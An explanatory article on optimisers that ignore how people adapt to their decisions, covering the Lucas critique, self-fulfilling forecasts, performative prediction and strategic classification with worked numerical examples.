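# Optimising systems whose models of people leave out adaptation and resistance

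## The assumption that people will go on behaving as before

An optimiser is any system that uses a model of the world to search for the action that scores highest on an objective. A ministry that plans with a set of equations is an optimiser, and so is a program that sets delivery fees or shortlists job applicants. If the action affects people, the model must contain some assumption about what they will do. The simplest assumption is that they will go on doing what past records show them doing. This is often good enough for small decisions that nobody notices. It fails when people notice a decision, or feel its effects, and change what they do. Economists have argued about this failure since the 1930s and call its best-known statement the Lucas critique. Computer scientists study a related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction alters the behaviour it predicts.

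### The parts of the problem

The *objective* is the quantity the optimiser maximises or minimises, such as tax recovered or minutes of delay. The *human model* is the optimiser's set of assumptions about what people will do, including how they will respond to the optimiser. A *policy* is the rule, price, schedule or decision procedure the optimiser adopts.

The optimiser and the people it models form a loop. The optimiser fits its human model to records of past behaviour, uses the model to forecast a score for each candidate policy, and adopts the policy with the highest forecast. The result then depends on how people act under that policy. But the records describe behaviour under the old policy, while the score is a forecast for a policy that people have not yet experienced. A human model that leaves out people's response to the policy assumes that they will behave the same way under both.

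*Adaptation* is any change in people's behaviour that the policy causes, whether or not they mean to affect the policy. An honest taxpayer who stops claiming a deduction because she dreads an audit has adapted. *Gaming* is changing what the system measures in order to get a better decision, without changing what the measurement stands for. A taxpayer who moves a false claim from a line that attracts audits to one that does not is gaming the audit rule, since the return looks cleaner but is just as false. *Resistance* is action meant to block, evade or undo the policy, alone or with others, such as refusing to file or suing to stop the audits. Gaming and resistance are both forms of adaptation, and they overlap, because someone who hides a claim from auditors is also evading them. People who game a rule work within it and may be happy for it to stay, whereas people who resist want to be rid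 of it or out of its reach.

An environment is *reactive* if behaviour in it depends on the policy in use. Suppose a clinic moves its first appointments to seven in the morning, and more patients miss them because the first bus arrives at half past. The patients want the same things as before, but their attendance depends on the appointment times. A reactive environment is also *strategic* if people choose their responses to serve their own goals, as when patients learn that the clinic double-books and start arriving an hour early to be seen first. The clinic could learn how appointment times affect attendance by trying a few schedules and counting the patients who attend. Strategic behaviour is harder to learn this way because people can invent responses that the clinic has never recorded.

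### A tax agency with 200 audits

An invented tax agency receives 1,000 returns a year and can audit 200 of them. Last year 200 returns claimed a certain deduction, and 40 of those (one in five) were false, compared with 16 of the other 800 (one in fifty). An optimiser chooses audits to find as many false returns as possible, and an audit always exposes a false return. Based on last year's rates, the optimiser spends all 200 audits on returns with the deduction and forecasts that 40 will be false.

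After word of the plan gets out, three quarters of the 40 evaders drop the deduction and put their false claims on other lines. This is their *best response*, the action that serves a person best given the policy in use. The agency audits all 170 returns that still claim the deduction and finds the 10 false ones. It uses its 30 spare audits on a random selection of the other 830 returns and finds one or two more. In total, it finds about 12 false returns instead of the 40 it had forecast.

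| | Last year's records | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with the deduction | 200 | 170 |
| False among them | 40 (20%) | 10 (5.9%) |
| Other returns | 800 | 830 |
| False among them | 16 (2%) | 46 (5.5%) |
| False returns in all | 56 | 56 |

If the agency had chosen its 200 audits at random, it would have found 11 on average. Refitting the model to the new records will not restore the old forecast, because the pattern the optimiser exploited has almost disappeared.

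The agency wanted to find false returns, and the optimiser counted how many were found, so the objective was correct. The number of evaders did not change. The only error was assuming that evaders would stay where auditors had found them the year before.

A second agency has the opposite fault. It wants to recover unpaid tax, but its staff set the optimiser to maximise the number of false returns found. Auditing small deductions would find 40 false returns owing $100 each, while auditing business accounts would find 10 owing $5,000 each. The optimiser forecasts both numbers correctly, accounting for every taxpayer's reaction, and picks the deductions because they yield more false returns. The auditors find 40, as forecast, and recover $4,000 when they could have recovered $50,000.

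An optimiser with a wrong model of people misses its forecast, while one with a wrong objective can hit its forecast exactly and still produce a result that the people who chose the objective regret. With a better model of people, the first agency would have expected 12 finds and could have looked for another plan, but the second would only have become better at finding hundred-dollar errors. Many real systems have both faults, especially where the objective is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted, and people can manipulate it. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws concern this case.

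### The Lucas critique

Governments that manage an economy face the audit problem on a larger scale. By the 1960s their advisers used large econometric models, systems of equations fitted to past data, to forecast the next few quarters and to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas accepted the use of these models for short-term forecasting but rejected their use for comparing policies.

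He wrote the standard method as a single equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x represents outside influences (including government decisions), and ε is a random shock. The symbol θ is a list of fixed numbers that describe behaviour, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimate θ from past data, then compare the outcomes the model predicts for different paths of x. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when x changes.

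Lucas argued that it will not. The numbers in θ summarise the decision rules of households and firms. Those rules rest on what people expect, and what people expect depends on how the government behaves. In his corrected version the policy itself follows a rule with parameters λ, and θ becomes a function of λ:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Here η is another random disturbance. A new policy is a new λ, which alters both the path of x and the behaviour of everyone who responds to x. The economist therefore has to estimate how θ varies with λ, which is much harder than estimating a single θ.

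A model can therefore track the economy closely and still be worthless for choosing a policy. Forecasters who keep correcting their equations for recent errors do well over a few quarters, and Lucas praised them for it. But their success is evidence only of how people behave under the existing policy. The tax optimiser's figure of one in five might likewise have held for years if the agency had kept auditing as it did last year.

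Leaving out people's response can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Lucas's example was the investment tax credit, a tax break for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by assuming that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses the credit against a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they hurry to buy before it lapses. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, and considered a credit that firms know to be off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching it on raised the amount of capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change method implied. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays in investment would lower the figure somewhat, but still expected the true effect to be several times the estimate.

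### Inflation and unemployment

The critique became famous through the Phillips curve, the tendency in older data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Many economists took the curve to mean that policymakers could choose lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), recalled that economists' models of the late 1960s paired a lasting unemployment rate of 4% with inflation of 4%, and that many economists urged deliberate inflation on that basis.

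Lucas had shown how such a curve can appear in the data without being on offer to a government. Sellers see the price of their own product at once and the general price level only imperfectly. When their price rises they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or whether all prices are going up. They guess that it is some of each and produce a little more. Output therefore rises above normal when prices run ahead of what people expected:

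output = normal output + a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

In an example with invented numbers, a is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects it to be 2%. Output is 1% above normal in a year when inflation happens to reach 4%, and 1% below normal in a year when inflation is zero. An economist who plots these years sees a stable line on which each extra point of inflation comes with an extra half point of output. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, output is 1% above normal at first. Once sellers expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to normal, but inflation is twice what it was. In Lucas's model, the slope of the line also shrinks as the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then have more reason to attribute a rise in their own price to general inflation.

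The trade-off that the models predicted between inflation and unemployment failed to hold in the 1970s. According to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015), American inflation peaked at 12% in December 1974 and at more than 14% in March 1980, while unemployment reached 9% in January 1975. Lucas and Sargent wrote that, by the models' logic, the decade's inflationary bias should have produced the lowest unemployment since the 1940s. Unemployment instead rose to its highest level since the 1930s, which they called "econometric failure on a grand scale". They did not blame the models for the erratic course of policy itself. On their account, governments had good reason to want low unemployment, but the equations, like the tax agency's model, did not properly allow for people changing their behaviour, in this case sellers and workers who revise what they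 expect.

Lucas claimed little originality. He named Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman as sources, and credited the econometricians Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating most of his criticisms. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued that a permanent change in inflation does not change average unemployment. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace the argument back to 1938, when the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch criticised Tinbergen's work on business cycles. Frisch called a relation autonomous if it survives changes in the other relations around it, and he thought Tinbergen had found only patterns that hold while the rest of the system stays the same. In the 1950s, Marschak and Tinbergen understood that a policy could change the structure of an economy, but judged that few policies would. Lucas disagreed with their generation about how often this problem arises.

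### The proposed cure

Lucas proposed finding quantities that do not depend on policy and deriving behaviour from them. His candidates were tastes, such as how willing people are to work more this year and less next, and technology, such as how easily firms can store what they make. He added Muth's assumption of *rational expectations*, which holds that the probabilities people assign to events match the true ones, given the information they have. When an economist changes the policy rule in such a model, people's forecasts change, and so do the equations for what they buy and produce.

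People with rational expectations can still be wrong. The sellers in the inflation example have them and misread prices every year, but they do not go on expecting 2% inflation after years of 4%. Lucas also argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only if those people understand the policy as the outsiders do. He concluded that a government that wants to forecast its citizens' response must follow a known rule and be open with them about it. He thought that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of improvised, unannounced policy.

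Several of Lucas's opponents agreed with him about the problem but disliked his solution. Franco Modigliani accepted that policy can change the structure of an economy, but doubted that ordinary people know what a given rate of money growth means. He could imagine them responding far more to the announcement of a tax cut. Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the models under attack, complained that economists were using the same data to work out people's expectations and to fit the model, without checking either. His alternative, as Goutsmedt and colleagues describe it, was to survey consumers and businesses about what they expect and put the answers into the equations. This approach relies more on data and less on theory, but the modeller has to find a way to combine thousands of individual answers.

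A deeper objection is that the remedy still assumes that something beneath behaviour, such as people's preferences, stays fixed. Lucas wrote that one would *expect* tastes and technology to be reasonably stable among economies at a similar level of development, which is much weaker than showing that they are. A taxpayer whom the agency audits three years in a row may stop seeing honest filing as a duty and start seeing it as a contest, which would change her preferences as well as her forecasts.

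Rules of thumb raise the same difficulty. Many modern macroeconomic models use Guillermo Calvo's rule that a firm has a fixed chance of resetting its price in each period. A firm can tolerate this at 2% inflation, but at 50% it would reprice far more often, so the chance depends on inflation and therefore on policy. Economists often criticise the rule, and similar assumptions about long wage contracts, for this reason.

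The Lucas critique also applies to how models treat expectations. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the strategy of Lucas and Sargent is itself vulnerable to the critique's logic. This could happen because people who forecast well would also allow for the chance that the government will change its rule, but a model in which the rule changes once, by surprise, assumes they foresee everything except the change under study. The old method is still flawed, since it held expectations fixed as well as tastes. Tastes probably change more slowly than expectations. If so, a model built on tastes will go wrong later and by less.

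### How much behaviour shifts

The other objection was about the size of the effect. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) shows that most Keynesian economists accepted the critique's logic but asked when, if ever, it mattered in practice. Lucas and Sargent had conceded that this was an empirical question.

Alan Blinder tested whether the inflation of the 1970s had changed the way people forecast, using American data from 1955 to 1987. He modelled each quarter's inflation using unemployment and past inflation, with past inflation standing in for what people expected. If people had changed how they forecast, the weights on past inflation should have shifted, but he found no statistically significant shift. Blinder and Klein blamed oil and food prices for the bad years instead, and Otto Eckstein, working with a large commercial model, ranked the energy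 crisis as the main cause of both the inflation and the unemployment. These results are evidence against Lucas's critique as an explanation of the 1970s, but they are weaker support for the idea of a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment, because a relation that held under the policies a country tried may still break under a policy it did not try.

Olivier Blanchard studied a clearer change of policy. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, switched from steering interest rates to steering the money supply, and tightened policy sharply. Blanchard took equations from two large models and re-estimated them, adding the years after 1978 one at a time. The wage equation barely changed, at least until 1982. The equation linking short-term to long-term interest rates did change, as Lucas would have predicted. Blanchard warned that the wage equation's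 stability could mean either that people had not changed how they formed expectations or that expectations had little to do with wages.

Goutsmedt and colleagues also report an argument by Edmond Malinvaud that would fit this split. He held that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. A bond trader's income depends on the central bank's next move, but most people bargaining over a wage in 1980 had no such reason to study how the Federal Reserve set its targets.

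## Populations that change once a prediction or policy is in use

Lucas wrote about governments that change a rule, but a forecast can change behaviour without a new rule, because people read it and act on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. He argued that an authoritative forecast sets off economic activity that alters the outcome. If the forecaster publishes a figure corrected for this reaction, people react to the new figure and make it wrong as well.

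Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections the same year, found a way out of this regress. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them, and asked when a public forecast can still come true.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

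In a hypothetical election, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 lowers her share by 0.4 of a point, because some of her supporters stay at home. Each point below 50 raises her share by the same amount, because more sympathisers turn out. A forecast of 60 therefore produces a result of 56, and a corrected forecast of 56 produces 57.6. A forecast of about 57.1 produces a result of about 57.1, so the forecaster can publish it and be right.

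In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write the general case as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published forecast, y is the outcome and R is the reaction that links them. A correct public forecast is a *fixed point*, a value that R leaves unchanged. Simon's argument that one must exist can be shown on a graph of R for vote shares, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side and a diagonal where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the curve cannot lie below the diagonal, because no vote share is less than zero, and at a forecast of 100 it cannot lie above. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

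A proof that a correct forecast exists does not show that repeated correction will reach it. If each point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points instead of 0.4, a forecast of 54 would come true. But a forecaster who started at 60 and kept changing the forecast to match the latest result would get results of 45, 67.5 and 33.75, each further from 54 than the one before. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to depend on a series of corrected forecasts that closes in on some value. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply by those who proved the theorem, calls this a tempting mistake. The theorem establishes only that a correct forecast exists.

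The forecaster must know R to find the fixed point directly. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the candidate's supporters believed what they read, so that each point cost her 0.2, the correct forecast would be 58.3 rather than 57.1. There may also be several fixed points. When people do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, either a forecast of calm or a forecast of panic can come true if people believe it.

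Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy that trades under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Reactions that jump

The pencil argument fails if R has a gap, and institutions create such gaps whenever they act on a cut-off. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating without help and a 70% chance with it, and counsellors help everyone whose forecast is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% gets the student help and raises the true chance to 70%, while any forecast of 50% or more leaves it at 40%, so no forecast is correct.

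*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get round the gap by randomising. With 300 such students, the school could publish 49.9% for 100 of them, chosen by lot, and 50% for the other 200. The counsellors would help only the first group, so a lottery inside the forecasting model would decide which third of the students get help. In the first group 70 would graduate, and in the second 80, for a total of 150 out of 300. The forecast is therefore correct for anyone who treats 49.9% and 50% as the same number, which is roughly what the mathematical guarantee requires.

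### Performative prediction

Machine learning theory long left out this loop, because its standard set-up assumes that the people a model is applied to resemble those in its training data, whatever the model predicts about them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the later survey its name, dropped this assumption. In the paper, θ stands for the numbers that define a deployed model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people generate once that model is in use. This θ corresponds to Lucas's λ, which described policy; his θ described behaviour. The function D, called the distribution map, is the true response that a model of people has to capture.

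A loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly model θ does on one person's data z. The *risk* of a model is its average loss on some population D, and its *performative risk* is its average loss on the population that it brings about:

Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(θ; z) when z comes from D

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model s is *performatively stable* if no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(s)). Once s is in use and people have responded, an analyst who collects new data and refits the model gets s again. A model o is *performatively optimal* if no other θ has a lower PR(θ), which is the risk of θ on the behaviour that θ itself would cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the optimum as the solution of a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other then responds. They liken a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it generates never contradict it.

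The definition includes effects that people do not intend. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that sends a departing concert crowd down a quiet country road, filling it with traffic. The drivers want to get home and have no interest in the forecast. The framework also covers people who deliberately alter their data to get a better decision.

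### A charge for parking

Suppose a town sets a charge θ for its car park. Demand averages 10 − εθ, so it falls by ε on average for each unit added to the charge. A higher charge needs more wardens, and enforcing it costs θ²/2. The town's gain is the charge times demand, minus this cost. The car park has been free until now, so demand has averaged 10. The true value of ε is 0.5, but the town doesn't know this.

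An optimiser that treats demand as a fixed number z maximises θz − θ²/2, which is highest at θ = z. It therefore sets a charge of 10 and forecasts a gain of 100 − 50 = 50. Demand then falls to 5, so revenue is 50. The wardens also cost 50, so the gain is zero.

Machine learning practitioners usually respond by retraining the model. The optimiser takes the new demand of 5, treats it as fixed, and sets a charge of 5. Demand recovers to 7.5, so the next charge is 7.5. The charges after that are 6.25 and about 6.9, and the sequence settles at 6.67. Demand at that charge is also 6.67, and the town gains 22.2.

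An optimiser that models how demand responds to θ substitutes 10 − 0.5θ for demand before it searches. The gain is then 10θ − θ², which has a maximum of 25 at θ = 5.

| Method, with ε = 0.5 | Charge | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat demand as fixed | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Retrain until the charge settles | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Model the response | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Retraining recovers most of the loss, and in this example it reaches the best charge of 5 on its second round, then moves away from it. Demand at that point is 7.5. If it stayed there, raising the charge to 7.5 would increase the town's gain from 25 to 28.1. But drivers respond to the new charge, and the town gets 18.75. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this by splitting performative risk into how well a new model does on the current population and how much that changes when the population moves. Retraining improves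 the first part but doesn't account for the second, which here leaves the town's gain 9.4 below the predicted 28.1.

In the tax agency's case, the missed forecast revealed that the model of people was wrong. At a charge of 6.67, the optimiser's model still assumes that drivers do not respond to the charge, but its forecast of 22.2 is correct every month. An auditor who checked forecasts against results would find nothing wrong.

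### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the population, the most that its data can move when the model moves by one unit. Movement in the data is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as θ changes. When γ is large, a change in the data moves the best model less. The smoothness constant β is the most that the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change when a data point moves by one unit.

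The proof bounds the effect of a change in the model over one round of retraining. Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which shifts the best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below one, each retraining reduces the model's distance from the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. In the car park example, the loss is the gain with its sign reversed, θ²/2 − θz, and γ and β both equal 1. The ratio is therefore ε, or 0.5, and the distance to 6.67 halves in each round.

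The same example shows that the limit is tight. With ε = 1, the charge alternates between 10 and 0 for ever. With ε = 1.5, retraining diverges. A charge that starts at 5 goes to 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1, and then becomes negative, which means the town would pay drivers to park. If the town kept the charge from falling below zero, it would alternate between free parking and a charge so high that the car park stood empty.

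Smaller steps can stop the swings. If the town moves its charge only a tenth of the way towards each newly calculated value, the charge settles at the stable value of 4 even with ε = 1.5. (Perdomo and colleagues' general guarantee for a small-step method, ε < γ/(β + γ), is narrower than the one for full retraining and does not cover this town. The condition is only sufficient, so the method can also settle when it is not met.) But the town gains only 8 at a charge of 4, less than two thirds of the 12.5 it would gain at the best charge, 2.5.

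The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three conditions fails. The loss functions of neural networks are generally not strongly convex in their parameters. A school that uses a cut-off to decide who gets help violates the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in the model can move a student from no help to full help.

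### Accurate forecasts that tell people nothing

Perdomo later removed the smoothness condition for cases in which a prediction affects the outcome but does not change a person's recorded features, as when a forecast of heart disease changes a patient's treatment but not her age or smoking history. His method is to publish a series of predictors, observe what happens under each, and then use one drawn at random from the series for each new case. The resulting predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They are also calibrated within any group of people that the designer lists in advance. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, much as in ordinary statistics, so reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as much data.

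This answers Morgenstern more fully than the papers of 1954 did, since it gives a practical procedure and works even when reactions to a forecast change abruptly. But Perdomo also showed that this achievement can be of little value. In his example, a single yes-or-no event has probability p + 0.01 when the published forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. No fixed forecast is correct, because the event's probability always differs from it by 0.01. A forecaster who randomly announces either 50% or very slightly more is calibrated.

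That forecaster's average squared error is 1/4, the same as from predicting 1/2 for every toss of a fair coin. The predictions explain none of the variation in the outcome, and their error is the highest possible in this problem. Always announcing 0 would make the event almost impossible, and always announcing 1 would make it almost certain. Either strategy would have an error of 0.01.

So a predictor can match the behaviour it induces and still be the worst available choice. Perdomo proved that calibration of this kind leads to performative stability and argued that such methods naturally reach stability rather than optimality. The example also shows that low error is an odd goal for a forecast that makes itself true. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, although the event might be a bank failure that only a forecast of 1 would cause. A contributor to the discussion of the Alignment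 Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy also gains by making the outcome more predictable.

### Decisions in sequence

The car park optimiser makes one choice and the population responds once, but many optimisers make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems for such tasks, usually describes them as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state. A policy assigns actions to states.

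Suppose the clinic that double-books decides every hour whether to put one patient or two into each slot. The state is the number of people waiting, and the transition probabilities give the likely length of the queue an hour later. In records from years of single booking, a fifth of patients miss their appointments, so double booking seems to fill empty slots with little extra waiting. Once patients start arriving early, the same decision at the same queue length leads to a longer queue than the records imply, and the error carries into every later hour of the day.

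In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and colleagues (2022) let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Their method searches over how often a policy would visit each state and take each action there. The transition probabilities determine which frequencies are possible, so when patients respond, both the set of options and the options' scores change, a difficulty that the car park did not have. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated optimisation still reaches a stable policy if rewards and transitions change smoothly with those frequencies and the optimiser adds a regularising term to its objective. This term supplies the curvature that γ provided in the earlier theorem.

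Their proof covers problems with few enough states to list in a table. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends it to larger problems with a linear structure, and bounds the distance between the stable policy and the optimal one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that all previous methods aim for a stable policy, which can be suboptimal. In each round, those methods hold the transitions at their latest values and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so they ignore how the transitions vary with the policy. The paper proposes a method that takes this variation into account and aims for the optimal policy.

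The smoothness assumption is hard to defend for people, who may put up with a rule for months and then all change their habits in the same week. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the assumption and lets the optimiser draw a policy at random at the start of each episode. It assumes that the environment reacts to the policy drawn, which would suit a clinic whose patients can see in the morning whether it is double-booking. If patients know only that the clinic double-books on some days, they will respond to the mixture of policies, a case the paper sets aside.

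### What an optimiser has to observe

A town that has only ever charged one price can't estimate ε, because it has a single point on the demand line and lines of every slope pass through that point. Retraining changes the charge and so provides a second point. After two rounds, demand was 5 at a charge of 10 and 7.5 at a charge of 5. If the line is straight and nothing else has changed, these give ε = 0.5, and the optimiser could set the best charge and keep it. Ordinary retraining loses this information because it fits each new model to the latest demand without recording the charge that produced it.

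Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, make the same point about predictions for individuals. Most data sets record people's features and outcomes, but to estimate how predictions affect outcomes, an analyst also needs to know what the model in use at the time predicted for each person. The analyst can then train a second model with that prediction as an input. Without it, a new model will make errors whenever its predictions differ from the old model's. If outcomes shift by α for each unit of prediction, the extra prediction loss grows with the square of α and with the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. A lender whose new scoring model differs twice as much from the old one should expect four times the extra prediction loss.

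Recorded predictions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Most models are deterministic, so two applicants with the same features always get the same score. If every applicant with a low income received a high-risk score and an expensive loan, the records cannot show whether the low income or the expensive loan caused the defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify circumstances in which the two come apart:

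- The lender may have added some randomness to its scores, for privacy or fairness, so that similar people received different ones.
- Scores may come in a few coarse bands, so that people with almost the same income fall on either side of a boundary.
- The old model may have been more intricate than the real relation between income and default, so that its scores vary in ways that income alone would not explain.

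The analysis assumes that each person responds only to their own prediction and that features stay the same. Drivers violate the first assumption, because a route slows when other people follow the same advice. Loan applicants violate the second when they tidy their accounts to impress the lender.

Sampling further limits what an optimiser can learn about a population. According to *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), earlier work on stability and optimality did not address whether one can learn about the whole population from a finite sample when predictions change the people in the sample or the population. For example, an employment office may send jobseekers who are predicted to have poor prospects on a training course that improves their chances of finding work. If those jobseekers make up much of the sample, the office will learn more about people who have taken the course and less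 about everyone else.

### Prediction in hospitals, schools and banks

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on how predictions change what they predict and concluded that practitioners have no straightforward way to judge how strong or serious the effect is in a given use. They propose a matrix for rating a system on both counts and gauging how much technical or human intervention it needs. There is little doubt that the effect exists. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list studies in which bank scores altered clients' finances through the interest rate, price estimates on the property site Zillow moved sale prices, and pupils, athletes and employees did better when others expected more of them.

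Two hospital examples in Fybish and Susnjak show that accuracy is a poor guide, because a model that helps patients can look less accurate than one that may hasten their deaths. The first model estimates the chance that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high score prompts staff to follow the patient up, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrained the model on those records without noting who had been followed up, it would rate such patients as low-risk, and staff would stop following up the people who benefit from it. The second model estimates the chance of death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks correct.

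In the readmission case, the hospital wants to prevent the readmissions its model predicts, which would make the high scores wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that schools likewise intend their graduation forecasts to change who graduates. A hospital that judges its model on accuracy therefore has the wrong objective, and perhaps also a wrong model of how patients respond. Better data on patients' responses could correct the model but not the objective.

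Kehrenberg and colleagues also explain why theorists so often settle for a stable model rather than an optimal one. Designers can check stability by deploying the model once and refitting it. To check optimality, they must know how people would have behaved under every alternative, and each alternative that a bank or hospital tries affects real borrowers or patients. Designers who know the response well enough to simulate it can test the alternatives on a computer, but they then already have most of the human model that the exercise was supposed to supply.

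The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same behaviour, whatever came before it. In the car park example, demand at a charge of 5 is 7.5 whether the previous charge was 0 or 10. Real populations are likely to break this assumption. Some drivers who left when the town charged 10 will have found another place to park, and they may not come back when the charge is halved. Extensions of the theory add a state that carries over from one deployment to the next. The town would then have to estimate how demand depends on past charges as well as the current one, and its experiment with a charge of 10 would have changed the response it was trying to measure.

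## People who alter their behaviour to pass a rule

Applicants for loans, jobs and college places often study the rule that will decide their case, then change whatever it measures. They are trying to influence the decision, unlike drivers who give up on a car park when the charge rises. Computer scientists call the design of rules for such applicants *strategic classification*. It is a special case of performative prediction where the data shift because each person makes a calculated choice. Brückner and Scheffer analysed spam filters this way in 2011, and Hardt and colleagues gave the general problem its present form in 2016.

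### The applicant's calculation

In this Stackelberg game, the decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives a decision for every set of features x, such as a test score or a list of debts. Each person then chooses which features to show. Changing x to x′ costs c(x, x′) in money, time or effort, and the best response is

b(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

*Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) represents rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection and nobody will give up more than 2 to get it. People whom the rule already accepts do nothing, and neither do people so far from passing that they would have to give up more than 2. Everyone in between changes just enough to pass.

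The decision-maker wants f(b(x)) to match each person's true label y, such as whether they will repay a loan. Ordinary machine learning instead matches f(x) to y, which leaves out b, the model of how people respond to the rule.

### Moving the threshold

A hypothetical college has 1,000 applicants whose true scores on an entrance test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those with true scores of 60 or above are qualified. Coaching in exam tricks raises a score without teaching the subject, and each extra point costs a tenth of what a place is worth to an applicant. An applicant will therefore pay for up to ten extra points if that is enough to get in.

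With a threshold of 60, the college expects to admit 400 qualified students. But everyone who would have scored at least 50 without changing their behaviour manages to pass, so the college admits 500 people, a fifth of them unqualified.

A threshold of 70 restores accuracy, because nobody with a true score below 60 can afford enough coaching to reach it. But the 100 qualified applicants between 60 and 70 must now buy coaching to get places they would have got for free if the test measured true scores. On average they spend half of what the place is worth, and those just above 60 spend nearly all of it.

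| Threshold | Admitted | Unqualified among them | Spent by qualified applicants | Spent by unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 65 | 450 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 400 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

(Spending is in units of the value of one place.)

Applicants spend the same total at all three thresholds, but raising the threshold shifts the spending from unqualified people to qualified ones. Milli and colleagues examined this burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). Geary and colleagues point out that once a rule's designer accounts for gaming, people who would never have thought of gaming the rule must do so or risk rejection. They add that nobody has yet found an adequate answer to this.

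With the cutoff at 70, the college's model of its applicants is correct and its forecast comes true, so any fault is in the objective, which counts wrong decisions but ignores what applicants spend. A college that counted both would weigh each one-point increase separately. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 keeps out ten unqualified people, as does raising it from 69 to 70, but the first increase adds half the value of one place to what qualified applicants spend, while the second adds the value of 9.5 places.

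If this college retrains on the latest scores each year, its threshold will settle at 65, although the most accurate threshold is 70. In the first year, nearly everyone who reports a score of exactly 60 is unqualified, so the college raises the threshold to 61. The following year, 90 of the 100 people bunched at the threshold are unqualified, and the year after that, 80 are. At 65, half of them are qualified, and raising the threshold again seems to turn away as many qualified applicants as unqualified ones. The college therefore stops at 65, which is performatively stable, and keeps admitting 50 unqualified students a year.

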